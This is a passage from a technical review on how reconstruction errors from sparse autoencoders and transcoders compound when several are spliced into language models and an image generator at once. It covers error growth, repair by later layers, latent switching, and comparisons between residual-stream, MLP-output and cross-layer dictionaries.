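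Patrawala and colleagues found no such opposition in GPT-2, the model used for Gurnee's results and most of the work on plateaus, so it is unknown whether a model family with strong layer correction would show the same gap between SAE errors and random ones. The opposing responses in the rounded Qwen3-32B are some evidence that correction reduces accumulated error.

### The size of an error at each depth

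Three studies from 2026 followed an artificial error through the layers, and they disagree about what happens to it.

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), errors that changed an activation's direction grew 24.8-fold by the final layer, while errors of the same initial size that changed only its length grew 7.8-fold. These figures measure absolute size, so they overstate the growth relative to the signal if activations in the residual stream also got longer. The difference between them still agrees with Gurnee's finding that changes in length are less harmful.

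*Chaos in reason* (2026) describes an error that grows rapidly in the first few layers, stays roughly level through the middle of the network and shrinks in the last layers. In the middle layers, the error's size was almost exactly proportional to its starting size, so the gain barely depended on the starting size.

The size of an error affected whether it grew in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026), which added random noise to LLaMA-2-7B. The model absorbed noise with 1% of the activation's length, while noise with 0.01% built up with depth. The paper proposes that small errors pass through each layer linearly and can multiply, whereas larger ones trigger normalisation and other nonlinear effects that pull the activation back. But some of the build-up may have been rounding error. In *Chaos in reason*, 16-bit arithmetic imposed a floor on the error at about 0.05% of typical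 activation values, and the smaller noise was below that floor if the LLaMA-2 experiment used the same precision.

SAE errors are usually much larger than 1%, but their size doesn't by itself show that the model would absorb them, because none of the three studies used an SAE's error and those errors are concentrated in directions to which the model is more sensitive. The studies also leave the forward pass undisturbed after the first error, whereas a joint splice adds more errors at later layers.

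### Repair when the input is a reconstruction

Plateaus surround real activations, but after the first splice the stream carries a reconstruction instead. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents, matching some of the statistical and geometric properties of real ones. These resembled real activations in some tests but had no plateaus around them. A reconstruction of a particular activation is a milder case because it stays fairly close to the original, but it may still be less protected against the next error.

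Layers can move an unnatural activation back towards those the model normally produces. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, inserted random vectors with realistic statistics into three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. At many layers the inserted vectors became shorter, whereas real activations usually become longer. After several more layers, the inserted vectors began to lengthen at nearly the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gradually moves such vectors into regions where natural activations lie.

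They also found that different natural activations occupy separate regions, and that the layers stretch the space between them. The layers therefore tend to remove the error if a reconstruction is still in the region of the true activation. But if it has crossed into a neighbouring region, the same process will move it further from the true activation, and it will then look like a normal activation for the wrong text.

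The corrections between neighbouring layers could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose one layer writes a feature that the next layer normally erases, and an SAE between them drops it. If the next layer subtracted a fixed amount, it would create an error by subtracting a feature that was already gone. The scaling experiment suggests that this is mostly not a problem, because a layer subtracts less when less of the feature is present.

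Repair also happens gradually. Plateaus sharpen over many layers, and the artificial vectors in Llama needed several layers to start behaving normally. With an SAE at every layer, each one adds a new error before the model has repaired the last, so spacing the sites further apart probably lowers the gain per layer. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* studied a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the residual-stream error terms destroyed the circuit's performance, but restoring a narrow group of latents in the later-middle layers fully recovered it, which suggests that the unrepaired damage can be quite concentrated.

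Every perturbation experiment on plateaus, noise or missing layers disturbs the model once, so the gains they imply are for an otherwise clean forward pass. A joint splice could behave differently once the accumulated error reaches the edge of a plateau. If each SAE rotates the activation by 15° in an unrelated direction, and the layers neither enlarge nor repair the error, then in a space with hundreds of dimensions the cosines multiply. The total rotation is about 38° after seven splices and about 41° after eight, which is just past the point at which GPT-2 small's predictions began to change in Heimersheim and Mendel's experiment. SAE errors probably reach the edge sooner than random rotations do. The sum of the single-splice losses would not predict the change, because each 15° error on its own is well inside the plateau.

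## How a later dictionary handles an input that is already altered

When SAEs are spliced into several layers at once, the model's layers between the first and second SAE enlarge or partly repair the first SAE's error. The second SAE then encodes the activation with the resulting error included. It may remove that error, pass it on or replace it with a larger one, depending largely on whether the error changes which latents are active.

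### Clean error and response

Let $x$ be the clean input at a later site and $\delta$ the error that arrives there, so that the altered input is $x + \delta$. Measured from the clean input, the error just after the splice is

$$\text{SAE}(x+\delta) - x = \big[\text{SAE}(x) - x\big] + \big[\text{SAE}(x+\delta) - \text{SAE}(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the clean error, which a single splice at that site would also produce. The second is the response, which is the change that the incoming error causes in the SAE's output.

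The best realistic outcome is a response of zero, meaning the SAE's output is the same as if no earlier splice had happened. If this held for every SAE, a joint splice would do no more damage than splicing in the last SAE alone.

Published losses show that real SAEs fall well short of removing all incoming error. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sets of three and five SAEs both end at layer 30. If the SAE there removed all incoming error, the two sets would have the same loss, but the loss is 3.55 nats with three SAEs and 9.88 nats with five.

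### When the active set stays the same

Among inputs that activate the same latents, an SAE is a linear map plus a constant. *SplInterp* (2025) accordingly analyses SAEs as splines, which are functions built from simple pieces. ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all leave an active latent's value as it is, so within one piece the response is

$$W_{\text{dec},A}\,W_{\text{enc},A}\,\delta.$$

Here $A$ is the active set, $W_{\text{enc},A}$ contains the encoder rows for those latents, and $W_{\text{dec},A}$ contains the matching decoder columns. The rank of their product is at most the number of active latents. The output can change only along the decoder directions of latents that are already active, whatever the direction of $\delta$.

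That could make an SAE a very good filter. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and the SAEs in the experiment above keep 50 latents active. Suppose the product were an orthogonal projection onto a 50-dimensional subspace, which keeps the part of a vector in that subspace and deletes the rest. A random error has, on average, the same squared length in each of 4,096 perpendicular directions, so only $50/4096 \approx 1.2\%$ of its squared length would remain, or about 11% of its length. For a GPT-2 small SAE with 57 active latents and 768 dimensions, the figures would be 7.4% and 27%.

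In the simple model of accumulating errors, letting through a share $p$ of the incoming squared error gives

$$D_k = p\,g^2 D_{k-1} + s^2,$$

provided that the response is uncorrelated with the clean error. Even if the model's layers amplify squared errors by 1.5 between sites, a share of 1.2% would hold the total at $1.02\,s^2$. Ten splices would leave only 2% more squared error than one.

### Errors along feature directions

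SAE errors don't point in random directions. A later SAE can filter out material that it has no latents for, but it can't restore a feature that its input no longer contains. If the first SAE drops a feature and the layers in between don't recompute it, the second SAE's latent for that feature stays off. If the first SAE instead makes the feature 10% too weak, and the second SAE has an active latent for it, the second SAE passes on the shortfall.

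With a squared gain of 1.5 between sites, the total error keeps growing only if at least two thirds of the incoming squared error gets through each SAE. If the active set never changed and the SAE were a projection, most of the error would have to lie along the directions of already active latents for that much to get through. This seems unlikely, although nobody has published the share of error along those directions for a real pair of SAEs.

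In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear map from the clean activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. The paper interprets this as evidence of large linear subspaces that the SAE mostly fails to learn. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the figure is an average over coordinates, so it doesn't show that most of each error is predictable. If the next SAE fails to learn the same subspaces, it would have dropped that part of the activation anyway, so losing it earlier does little additional harm.

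The unpredictable part of the error seems to differ in kind from the predictable part. SAEs trained on it reconstructed their input less accurately than SAEs trained on the predictable part, and their latents were less interpretable, which suggests that it contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn. The SAE itself may create some of this error by choosing the wrong latents or giving them the wrong values. Such error lies along decoder directions, so a later SAE with similar latents would probably reproduce it.

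A second reason to doubt the 1.2% figure is that an SAE's encoder and decoder together needn't form a projection. Suppose a single latent reads along $w$ and writes along a unit direction $u$. It reconstructs a feature in direction $u$ at the correct strength only if $w \cdot u = 1$. If $w$ points 60° away from $u$, perhaps to avoid responding to a similar feature, its length must be 2. The latent then passes on four times as much squared random error as a projection would, and it doubles any error that points along $w$.

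If all 50 latents were like this and their decoder directions were perpendicular, 4.9% of a random error's squared length would pass through instead of 1.2%. Random errors would pass through at full size only if the encoder rows had a length of about 9. Tilted encoders therefore matter mainly for errors that lie along the encoder rows.

### When a latent switches

The linear formula stops applying once the incoming error turns a latent on or off. In a small example, the same SAE reduces one error and enlarges another that is only slightly bigger.

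Suppose a TopK SAE has three latents and keeps the two with the largest values. Each latent has the same encoder and decoder direction, and the three directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The clean input contains the three features at strengths $(5, 1, 0)$, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly. An error from an earlier splice then adds some of the third feature.

| Altered input | SAE output | Squared error before | Squared error after |
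|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0.9) | (5, 1, 0) | 0.81 | 0 |
| (5, 1, 1.1) | (5, 0, 1.1) | 1.21 | 2.21 |

In the first row, the SAE removes the error completely. In the second, the wrong latent replaces the right one, so the output gains a spurious feature and loses a correct one. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.95 would also remove the smaller error. Given the larger error, it would output $(5, 1, 1.1)$, which retains both the second feature and the error, and it would use three active latents instead of two.

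Now suppose that the third feature is present, and the clean input is $(5, 1, 0.9)$. The SAE outputs $(5, 1, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.81. An incoming error takes 0.1 off the second feature and adds 0.1 to the third, giving $(5, 0.9, 1)$. The output becomes $(5, 0, 1)$. An incoming error of length 0.14 has caused a change in the output of length 1.41, ten times as long.

However, the total squared error rises only from 0.81 to 1.01, because the response mostly cancels the clean error. The SAE loses one of two almost equally strong features on the clean input and the other on the altered input. Near such a tie, an SAE's output can therefore change a lot while its reconstruction gets only slightly worse. How much the model's predictions worsen depends on which of the two features the later layers need.

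Holding error terms fixed, as some circuit researchers do, makes the error from the same switch larger. The error term recorded on the clean input is $(0, 0, 0.9)$, which makes up for the missing third feature. After the switch, the latent writes that feature at strength 1 and the error term adds another 0.9, giving $(5, 0, 1.9)$. The squared error is 2, about twice what it would be without the error term.

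In TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the reconstruction jumps when the set of active latents changes, and a smaller incoming error doesn't make the jump smaller. In a TopK SAE, an arbitrarily small error can swap two latents whose values are nearly tied. In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent that turns on goes straight from zero to its threshold. A ReLU latent switches on and off smoothly because its value passes through zero.

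*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) proves that a one-layer encoder reliably finds the correct set of active latents if the true features overlap very little and few are present at once. For non-negative values, with $k$ features present and an error of $\epsilon$ in the learned weights, the cosine between any two features must be at most about $\epsilon/k$, and $k$ can be at most of the order of $1/\epsilon^2$.

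These limits mean that with 50 features present, the cosines must be below roughly $50^{-3/2} \approx 0.003$, up to an unspecified constant. Even random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016. The paper calls the limit on $k$ "rather restrictive". The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an SAE that violates them may still usually choose correctly, though this isn't guaranteed.

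### How easily active sets change

Small changes to a text can switch off many latents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" before and after adding an adjective such as "yellow". Adding the adjective typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share increased with depth, to about 50% in later layers after a single adjective, and tended to increase with each further adjective.

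The pattern appeared in SAEs for Gemma 3, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. TopK SAEs can't avoid some of it, because they limit the number of active latents, so any newly active latent displaces another. But Gemma's JumpReLU SAEs have no such limit and lost latents too. In synthetic data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs kept the latents for each feature when features appeared together, so SAEs don't inevitably lose latents.

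In the smallest Gemma model, Bolik and colleagues found that about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer had encoder values on the noun itself that were smaller in magnitude than their thresholds. Only a few were strongly negative, so most had fallen below threshold without being strongly suppressed. This is consistent with a modest error being enough to switch them off, though it doesn't show how far above their thresholds they had been. Mistral 7B was the main exception, with almost all such latents strongly negative.

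These rates are not error rates, because the model may represent a yellow shovel differently from a plain one, and an accurate SAE would then have to respond to that difference. In a joint splice, the text stays the same, so any latent that switches because of an earlier splice makes the later SAE's description of that text less accurate.

Bolik and colleagues also tested artificial errors, a setup closer to a joint splice. They summed random decoder directions, rescaled the sum to the length of the original activation, and counted how many of the SAE's latents switched off. In the Gemma models, sums with positive weights switched off many latents in early and middle layers, sometimes as many as the adjectives had. Negative or mixed weights switched off far fewer. In the other three models, positive, negative and mixed weights all switched off many latents.

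The artificial errors in this test are several times as long as a typical SAE error, so the loss rates probably overstate what one splice would cause. The test also didn't measure reconstruction error, so the results don't distinguish a harmless swap between nearly equal features from the loss of an important one.

Longer-range changes to a text seem to affect the active set more than local ones do. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared active sets on original and modified prompts and found that adding surrounding context or wrapping the prompt in other text changed the set more than adding stray punctuation or substituting words.

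### Quality on unfamiliar inputs

An altered input is also data that an SAE wasn't trained on. Researchers have more often tested SAEs on other kinds of new data, usually by giving the model longer passages or a different kind of text.

Two researchers tested Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs, which were trained on 128-token passages, on 100,000 tokens of web text in passages of up to 1,024 tokens. Reconstruction error and the number of active latents were normal up to position 128 and then rose sharply. The SAEs for the first few layers deteriorated most, while the SAE at the end of the model remained usable until about position 200.

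The activations at later positions were only very slightly shorter, so their length doesn't explain the failure. The researchers thought the learned position vectors were unlikely to explain all of it, because those vectors make up a much smaller part of the activation deeper in the model.

Splicing in even one SAE could badly damage the model's abilities. On a reading test with 20 sentences of context, GPT-2 small gets 41.9% of answers right. With one SAE in an early layer, it got almost none right, while with one in a later layer it kept about two thirds of its original accuracy. On a different test with shorter passages, early splices did little damage and late ones did more. An SAE that looks accurate on its training data can therefore fail badly on data that is only modestly different.

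*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a similar pattern for unfamiliar text. Samples unlike the training data needed more active latents, and the SAE often reconstructed them less accurately. A TopK SAE can't activate more latents, so unfamiliar text can only change which latents are active, their values, and the remaining error.

It's unclear how far these results carry over to joint splices. Unfamiliar text may contain features that the SAE never learned, whereas an earlier splice on ordinary text mostly weakens, drops or distorts familiar ones. A joint splice on long passages would combine both problems.

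One result from joint splices suggests that protecting later SAEs from altered inputs helps. The residualized SAEs of Poduval and colleagues subtract an affine prediction, computed from the previous reconstruction, before encoding. If an earlier error $d$ reaches the next site as $Md$, where $M$ is the matrix of the affine map, the subtraction removes it, so the active set is the same as it would have been on clean input.

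A drawback is that the method adds the prediction back afterwards, error included, so the SAE cannot filter out $Md$. On Gemma-2-9B, joint splices with these SAEs nevertheless raised the loss only about half as much as joint splices with ordinary ones. Keeping an SAE's inputs similar to those it was trained on may therefore help more than whatever filtering ordinary SAEs do. But this comparison is inconclusive, because residualized SAEs also learn different latents, and on Pythia-1.4B they did worse than ordinary SAEs in joint splices when very few latents were active.

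### Restoring later latents in Gemma-2-2B

The study of subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B shows what can happen to later latents when the error terms are removed. The model reads a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate" and must continue with "go" rather than "goes". The researchers kept only about 16,400 of 50,500 prompts, those on which the full model strongly preferred the correct verb, because the faithfulness score is unstable when the model has no clear preference.

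In one experiment, researchers replaced the residual-stream error terms at the last token with their averages in every layer except the last two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. Restoring about 25 of the most important latents around layers 18 and 19 to their clean values raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details of the procedure. It reached 1.0 only in a variant that restored 100 latents and set the error terms to zero instead of their averages.

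The damage built up over many layers. Removing the error terms from a short run of early layers left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, but removing them from eight consecutive layers, 11 to 18, lowered it to about 0.3. Layers 18 and 19 come just after attention has moved information about the subject to the last token.

So the layers after 19 can still use those latents if the latents are given the right values, and much of the damage comes from the values being wrong. They could be wrong for at least two reasons. The error terms may carry information about the subject that earlier SAEs fail to capture, in which case no later encoder could recover it. Or the information may survive, but in a form so unfamiliar that the later layers and SAEs mishandle it.

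One result suggests that missing information is at least part of the explanation. When the researchers swapped in error terms from a prompt with the opposite grammatical number, the model shifted towards the opposite verb. If error terms only kept the activation in a familiar form, swapping them between prompts shouldn't consistently affect the choice of verb.

Successful restoration is also weaker evidence than it looks. One of the latents at layer 18 represents a plural subject, which is nearly the answer to the task. The researchers acknowledge that setting it to its clean value could produce the right verb even if the original computation had gone through the error terms instead. A task that depends on a single piece of grammar may also be much easier to restore than ordinary text prediction, where the needed latents change from token to token.

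### Separating the causes

A more direct experiment would compare one later SAE's behaviour on clean and altered versions of the same activations. The experimenter would splice in an SAE at an earlier site, record $x$ and $x + \delta$ at the later site, and run the later SAE on both. The main quantity is the share of the incoming squared error that reaches the output,

$$\frac{\lVert \text{SAE}(x+\delta) - \text{SAE}(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

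A share near zero means the SAE filters out the error, and a share above 1 means the SAE amplifies it. Comparing the active sets would show how many latents switch. Computing $W_{\text{dec},A}W_{\text{enc},A}\,\delta$ with the clean active set and subtracting it from the actual response would give the effect of switching.

A control would repeat the measurements with random errors of the same length as $\delta$, some in uniformly random directions and others with the covariance of real activations. If the SAE filters out these errors but passes on the ones from earlier SAEs, the cause is the direction of the SAE errors. If it handles all three kinds badly, it is probably sensitive to any departure from a clean input.

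No published study appears to have done all of this, but the GPT-2 stress test includes a version of the first half. The researchers spliced in one SAE at a time and measured how well each later SAE reconstructed the resulting activations, using only the first 100 tokens of each passage. The later SAEs' reconstruction error tended to rise, especially when the splice was in an early layer. The layer 9 SAE got much worse whichever earlier layer had the splice, and the layer 3 SAE did particularly badly after a splice at layer 2. Most of the splices also increased the number of active latents in later SAEs.

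The rise in reconstruction error is hard to interpret, because the researchers seem to have measured it from the altered input, not the clean one. If a later SAE filtered out $\delta$ completely, its output would be $\text{SAE}(x)$, and its error measured from $x + \delta$ would be

$$\text{SAE}(x) - x - \delta.$$

If an SAE filtered out $\delta$ perfectly, its error measured against the altered input would be the clean error plus $\delta$. When these two are uncorrelated and equally long, their sum has twice the squared length of the clean error, so perfect filtering would look like a 100% increase in reconstruction error. The increase in active latents is better evidence against filtering, since an SAE that removed the error would not require extra latents. The test had no random errors for comparison, and its reported results don't show which latents switched.

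An even simpler experiment would feed an SAE its own output, with no model layers in between. If the SAE were a projection, the second pass would change nothing. A ReLU SAE trained with the usual sparsity penalty would probably shrink its latent activations again. In a TopK or JumpReLU SAE, the second pass could also turn latents on or off if they are close to the activation cutoff. This experiment would take only a few lines of code for any public SAE, but there seem to be no published results.

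## Splicing into MLP and attention outputs instead of the residual stream

An SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct everything the stream contains at that point, including any errors. Researchers can instead train an SAE on the output of one attention or MLP block, before the model adds that output to the stream. Splicing in this SAE replaces only that block's output, and everything from earlier layers bypasses the SAE through the skip connection.

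Suppose layer 2 writes a feature that layer 10 uses. With residual-stream SAEs at layers 3 to 9, seven SAEs in a row have to reconstruct the feature, and any of them can lose it. If the SAEs were on the MLP outputs of those layers instead, the feature would reach layer 10 without passing through any of them.

### Errors add up in the stream

The skip path preserves errors as well as features. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks, in order. The final stream vector is the embedding plus their sum. In a clean-input pass, each dictionary reconstructs the output that its block produced in the unmodified model, with an error $e_i$. The final vector is then

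$$\tilde{x}_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i + e_i) = x_{\text{final}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

In such a pass, the last overwrite of the residual stream keeps all earlier errors from reaching the end of the model, but errors spliced into MLP and attention outputs all reach it. If only the MLP outputs are replaced, attention still runs on the altered stream, and the resulting changes in its outputs are added to the stream along with the MLP errors.

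A clean-input pass is therefore much more informative at these sites, since it shows the combined effect of the separate errors without any drift in the dictionaries' inputs. A joint splice can still do less damage than this pass, because later blocks can respond to an error and partly cancel it. A clean-input pass over every block prevents this by fixing the blocks' outputs in advance.

For a joint splice, let $d_i$ be the total error in the stream after block $i$, let $f_i$ be the block's function and let $x_i$ be its clean input. Then

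$$d_i = d_{i-1} + \big[\text{SAE}_i\big(f_i(x_i + d_{i-1})\big) - f_i(x_i)\big].$$

The old error passes through in full, and the SAE affects only the bracketed term. A residual-stream SAE would remove an incoming error if the SAE's output didn't respond to that error, but an SAE on a block's output would leave the error in the stream even then. The error can shrink only if the block's output changes in a direction that opposes the error and the SAE preserves that change.

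Even so, errors at block outputs should usually be smaller, because each dictionary reconstructs a smaller vector. Suppose each layer of a 12-layer model adds an uncorrelated update of squared length $u^2$, and each SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained. If we ignore the embedding and assume that errors are uncorrelated and pass through later layers unchanged, twelve SAEs on the updates add $12 \times 0.1u^2 = 1.2u^2$ of squared error, or 10% of the final stream's $12u^2$. Twelve SAEs on the stream add $0.1u^2 + 0.2u^2 + \dots + 1.2u^2 = 7.8u^2$, or 65%.

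The gap narrows when updates partly cancel each other, because this shortens the residual stream without shrinking the errors. With the average cosine of −0.2 that Patrawala and colleagues measured between neighbouring updates, the figures would be 16% and 68%. The comparison also assumes that the dictionaries are equally accurate, but a block's output may be harder to reconstruct than the stream.

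Marks and colleagues saw milder damage when they removed only the error terms on attention and MLP outputs, which is consistent with this. But the residual-stream SAEs kept their own error terms in that test, so the stream between the damaged blocks wasn't untouched.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same sparse encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe it as a wider, sparsely activating approximation of an MLP layer. Circuit researchers like transcoders because they replace the MLP. MLPs are nonlinear, so a connection between two SAE latents that runs through one has to be estimated separately for each input.

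Transcoders seem to lose little accuracy compared with SAEs, even though they predict an output without taking it as input. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained both on three blocks of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], with the same architecture and training setup. At the same L0, the transcoders' errors were similar to or slightly smaller than the SAEs'.

That comparison used clean inputs. In a joint splice, the real MLP still processes the altered residual stream before an MLP-output SAE encodes the result. A transcoder replaces the MLP and takes the altered stream as its input, so it has to correct any errors the MLP would have corrected. This could matter a lot, because Shinkle and Heimersheim found that freezing the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large removed the plateaus that protect activations from small errors.

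Some evidence suggests that transcoders respond to errors quite differently from the MLPs they replace. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) flattened the derivative matrices of an MLP and its transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B into vectors and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between them.

For small errors equally likely to point in any direction, 0.3 is also the correlation between the two responses. If the responses are equally large on average, their mean squared difference is $2 - 2 \times 0.3 = 1.4$ times the mean square of the MLP's response. A frozen output, which doesn't respond at all, would give a factor of 1, so the transcoder would do worse than a frozen output for such errors. Real errors aren't spread evenly over all directions, and the transcoder may follow the MLP more closely in the directions where activations vary most.

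### Replacing every MLP in a language model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all 17 MLPs in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic (the first layer has no MLP). Attention ran as usual on the replacements' outputs.

Their replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $z_k$ for the latent values computed at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $l$ is

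$$\hat{m}_l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, z_k.$$

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. All the training inputs come from the unmodified model, but during a full replacement the encoders receive a residual stream that earlier predictions have altered, as later SAEs do in a joint splice.

The largest version had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its top next-token prediction matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts on which the original model's top prediction was correct and had a probability below 80%.

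Because the original was right on every test prompt, the replacement was also right on exactly half of them. The way the prompts were selected makes this result hard to extend to ordinary text. Leaving out confident predictions removes many tokens the replacement would probably have matched. Leaving out wrong predictions may have the opposite effect, since they are often low-confidence and a small error can then change the model's top choice.

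A 50% match could result from little damage at each layer. If each of the 17 replacements independently changed the top token on 4% of prompts, and no later one changed it back, about half the prompts would still match after all 17. Real replacements aren't independent, so this calculation gives only a sense of scale.

The match rate also can't be converted into nats. Suppose the original model gives its two best tokens probabilities of 0.35 and 0.33. Raising the second token's logit by 0.06 changes the top prediction and adds about 0.0004 nats of KL divergence. If the top token's probability instead falls from 0.79 to 0.30 and every other token stays below that, the prediction still counts as a match, although the loss has risen by almost one nat if that token is correct.

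### Why writing across layers may help

Transcoders trained separately for each layer matched the original model less often than cross-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. The cross-layer transcoders are larger, though, because each latent has a separate decoder vector for every layer it can write to. With 17 layers and equal numbers of latents at each, that averages nine decoder vectors per latent. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about as well on others.

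One probable reason for the difference is that information passes through fewer encoders. In a chain of separate transcoders, a concept that stays active through ten layers may have to be detected again at each one, from an increasingly inaccurate input. A cross-layer latent detects it once and writes its effects on all ten layers. But if the latent is wrongly active, the mistake also reaches all ten, and those errors could well be correlated.

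Two scores for Ameisen and colleagues' circuit graphs show the effect of path length. The graphs include error terms, so the scores measure how much of a prediction the latents explain, not how well the model runs without them. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from latents and prompt tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

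| Graph measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, one example prompt | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score, same prompt | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length, another prompt | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The two kinds of transcoder lose nearly the same share to error at each step, but paths through the per-layer graph have more steps. If a path loses the same share at every step, the expected replacement scores are $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the actual scores. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt.

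With shorter paths, however, the replacement no longer follows the original model's steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph reduced them all to latents in layer 1. If the original model does strengthen the concept layer by layer, the cross-layer replacement reaches the same output through different steps.

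Ameisen and colleagues tested compounding more directly with a local replacement model, which keeps fixed error terms, unlike a full replacement model, which runs on the predictions alone (Goodfire, *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*). They made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, froze attention in both, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably with depth.

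Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared difference after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries their errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers. Larger cross-layer dictionaries matched the original model's top token more often when the error terms were removed, but they were worse at predicting the size of later effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the local replacement's frozen normalisation causes much of this error in size.

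### Reconstruction and replacement can disagree

Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish reconstruction, meaning how closely a dictionary matches an MLP's output, from replacement, meaning how closely the whole modified model matches the original. They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and replacement by KL divergence and how often the two models agree on the top token.

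A much simpler substitute, tested against transcoders, keeps only the MLP's most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. Each neuron is one of the MLP's hidden units, and its positive and negative values count as different features. Without further adjustment, the substitute's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on Gemma 3 4B was above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. This is probably because Gemma 3 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream.

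Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, using a loss that combined reconstruction error at each layer with KL divergence from the original model. The KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, although the transcoders still had a much lower FVU. Adding further trained corrections to the pruned neurons reduced their FVU but not their KL divergence. Tuned neurons also had lower KL divergence than transcoders in several models.

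They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the neurons, whose correction was trained partly on KL divergence. Training the same linear map on the transcoders' outputs would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from that training.

Either way, FVU is a poor guide to joint damage here, as it is for single splices on the residual stream.

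### Thirty-two MLPs in an image generator

FLUX.1[schnell] is a transformer that turns noise into an image in four steps, running the whole network at each step. Its first 19 blocks have separate MLPs for image and text, and the other 38 blocks process the two together. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each MLP in the first 16 blocks, which cover only about 42% of the model's 76 MLPs. They say the 38 later blocks would need 38 more transcoders.

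FLUX multiplies each coordinate of an MLP's output by a gate value before adding it to the residual stream, so a reconstruction error $e$ in that output reaches the stream as $g \odot e$, where $g$ is the vector of gate values and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. A large error at the MLP's output can be harmless if the gate values are near zero in the coordinates where the error is large.

To trace circuits, Mazur and colleagues replace the MLPs with transcoders, add back the recorded errors, and freeze attention and the normalisation scale. The output stays unchanged, and they can measure the errors' contribution to any later latent exactly, as a sum over sites. Earlier latents supplied 46% of the traced input to later latents in the image stream and 84% in the text stream. Error terms supplied 30% in the image stream, but this figure overstates the transcoders' errors because part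 of it comes from connections that the tracing procedure left out to save computing time.

Errors in an image generator can also build up across steps, because each step starts from the image the previous one produced. Text-stream errors that affect what an image contains are probably most harmful in early steps. Suppressing the text latents for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, while suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none.

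### Comparing the results

| Work | MLPs replaced | Left running | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All 17 | Attention | Top-token match on selected prompts |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | MLPs in several language models | Attention | KL divergence on web text |
| Mazur and colleagues | 32 of 76, errors added back for tracing | Attention and later blocks | Reconstruction error and traced influence |

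Comparisons within each of these studies, such as cross-layer against per-layer transcoders in the same model, are fairly reliable. The studies can't be ranked against each other because their metrics (match rate, KL divergence and share of traced influence) have no common scale.

Replacing all 17 MLPs damaged the 18-layer model much less than splicing in seven residual-stream SAEs damaged Llama-3.1-8B. Those SAEs raised Llama's loss to about the level of a table of token frequencies. Such a table always predicts the same token, so it couldn't reach a 50% match rate on a varied set of prompts, as the 18-layer model did. The 18-layer model's dictionary had only 88 active latents per token, or about five per layer if that count covers all the layers, while each Llama SAE had 50.

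The intact skip path probably explains part of that difference, but the replacement also left every attention block untouched and used latents trained together across layers. A fair test would train SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of one model, with the same L0 per site. It would splice each set into the same layers, then the MLP and attention sets together, and measure KL divergence on the same text. Also running each set on clean inputs would separate the damage caused by the sum of the individual errors from the damage caused by how blocks and dictionaries respond to an altered stream.

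## Training the dictionaries or the model for joint splicing

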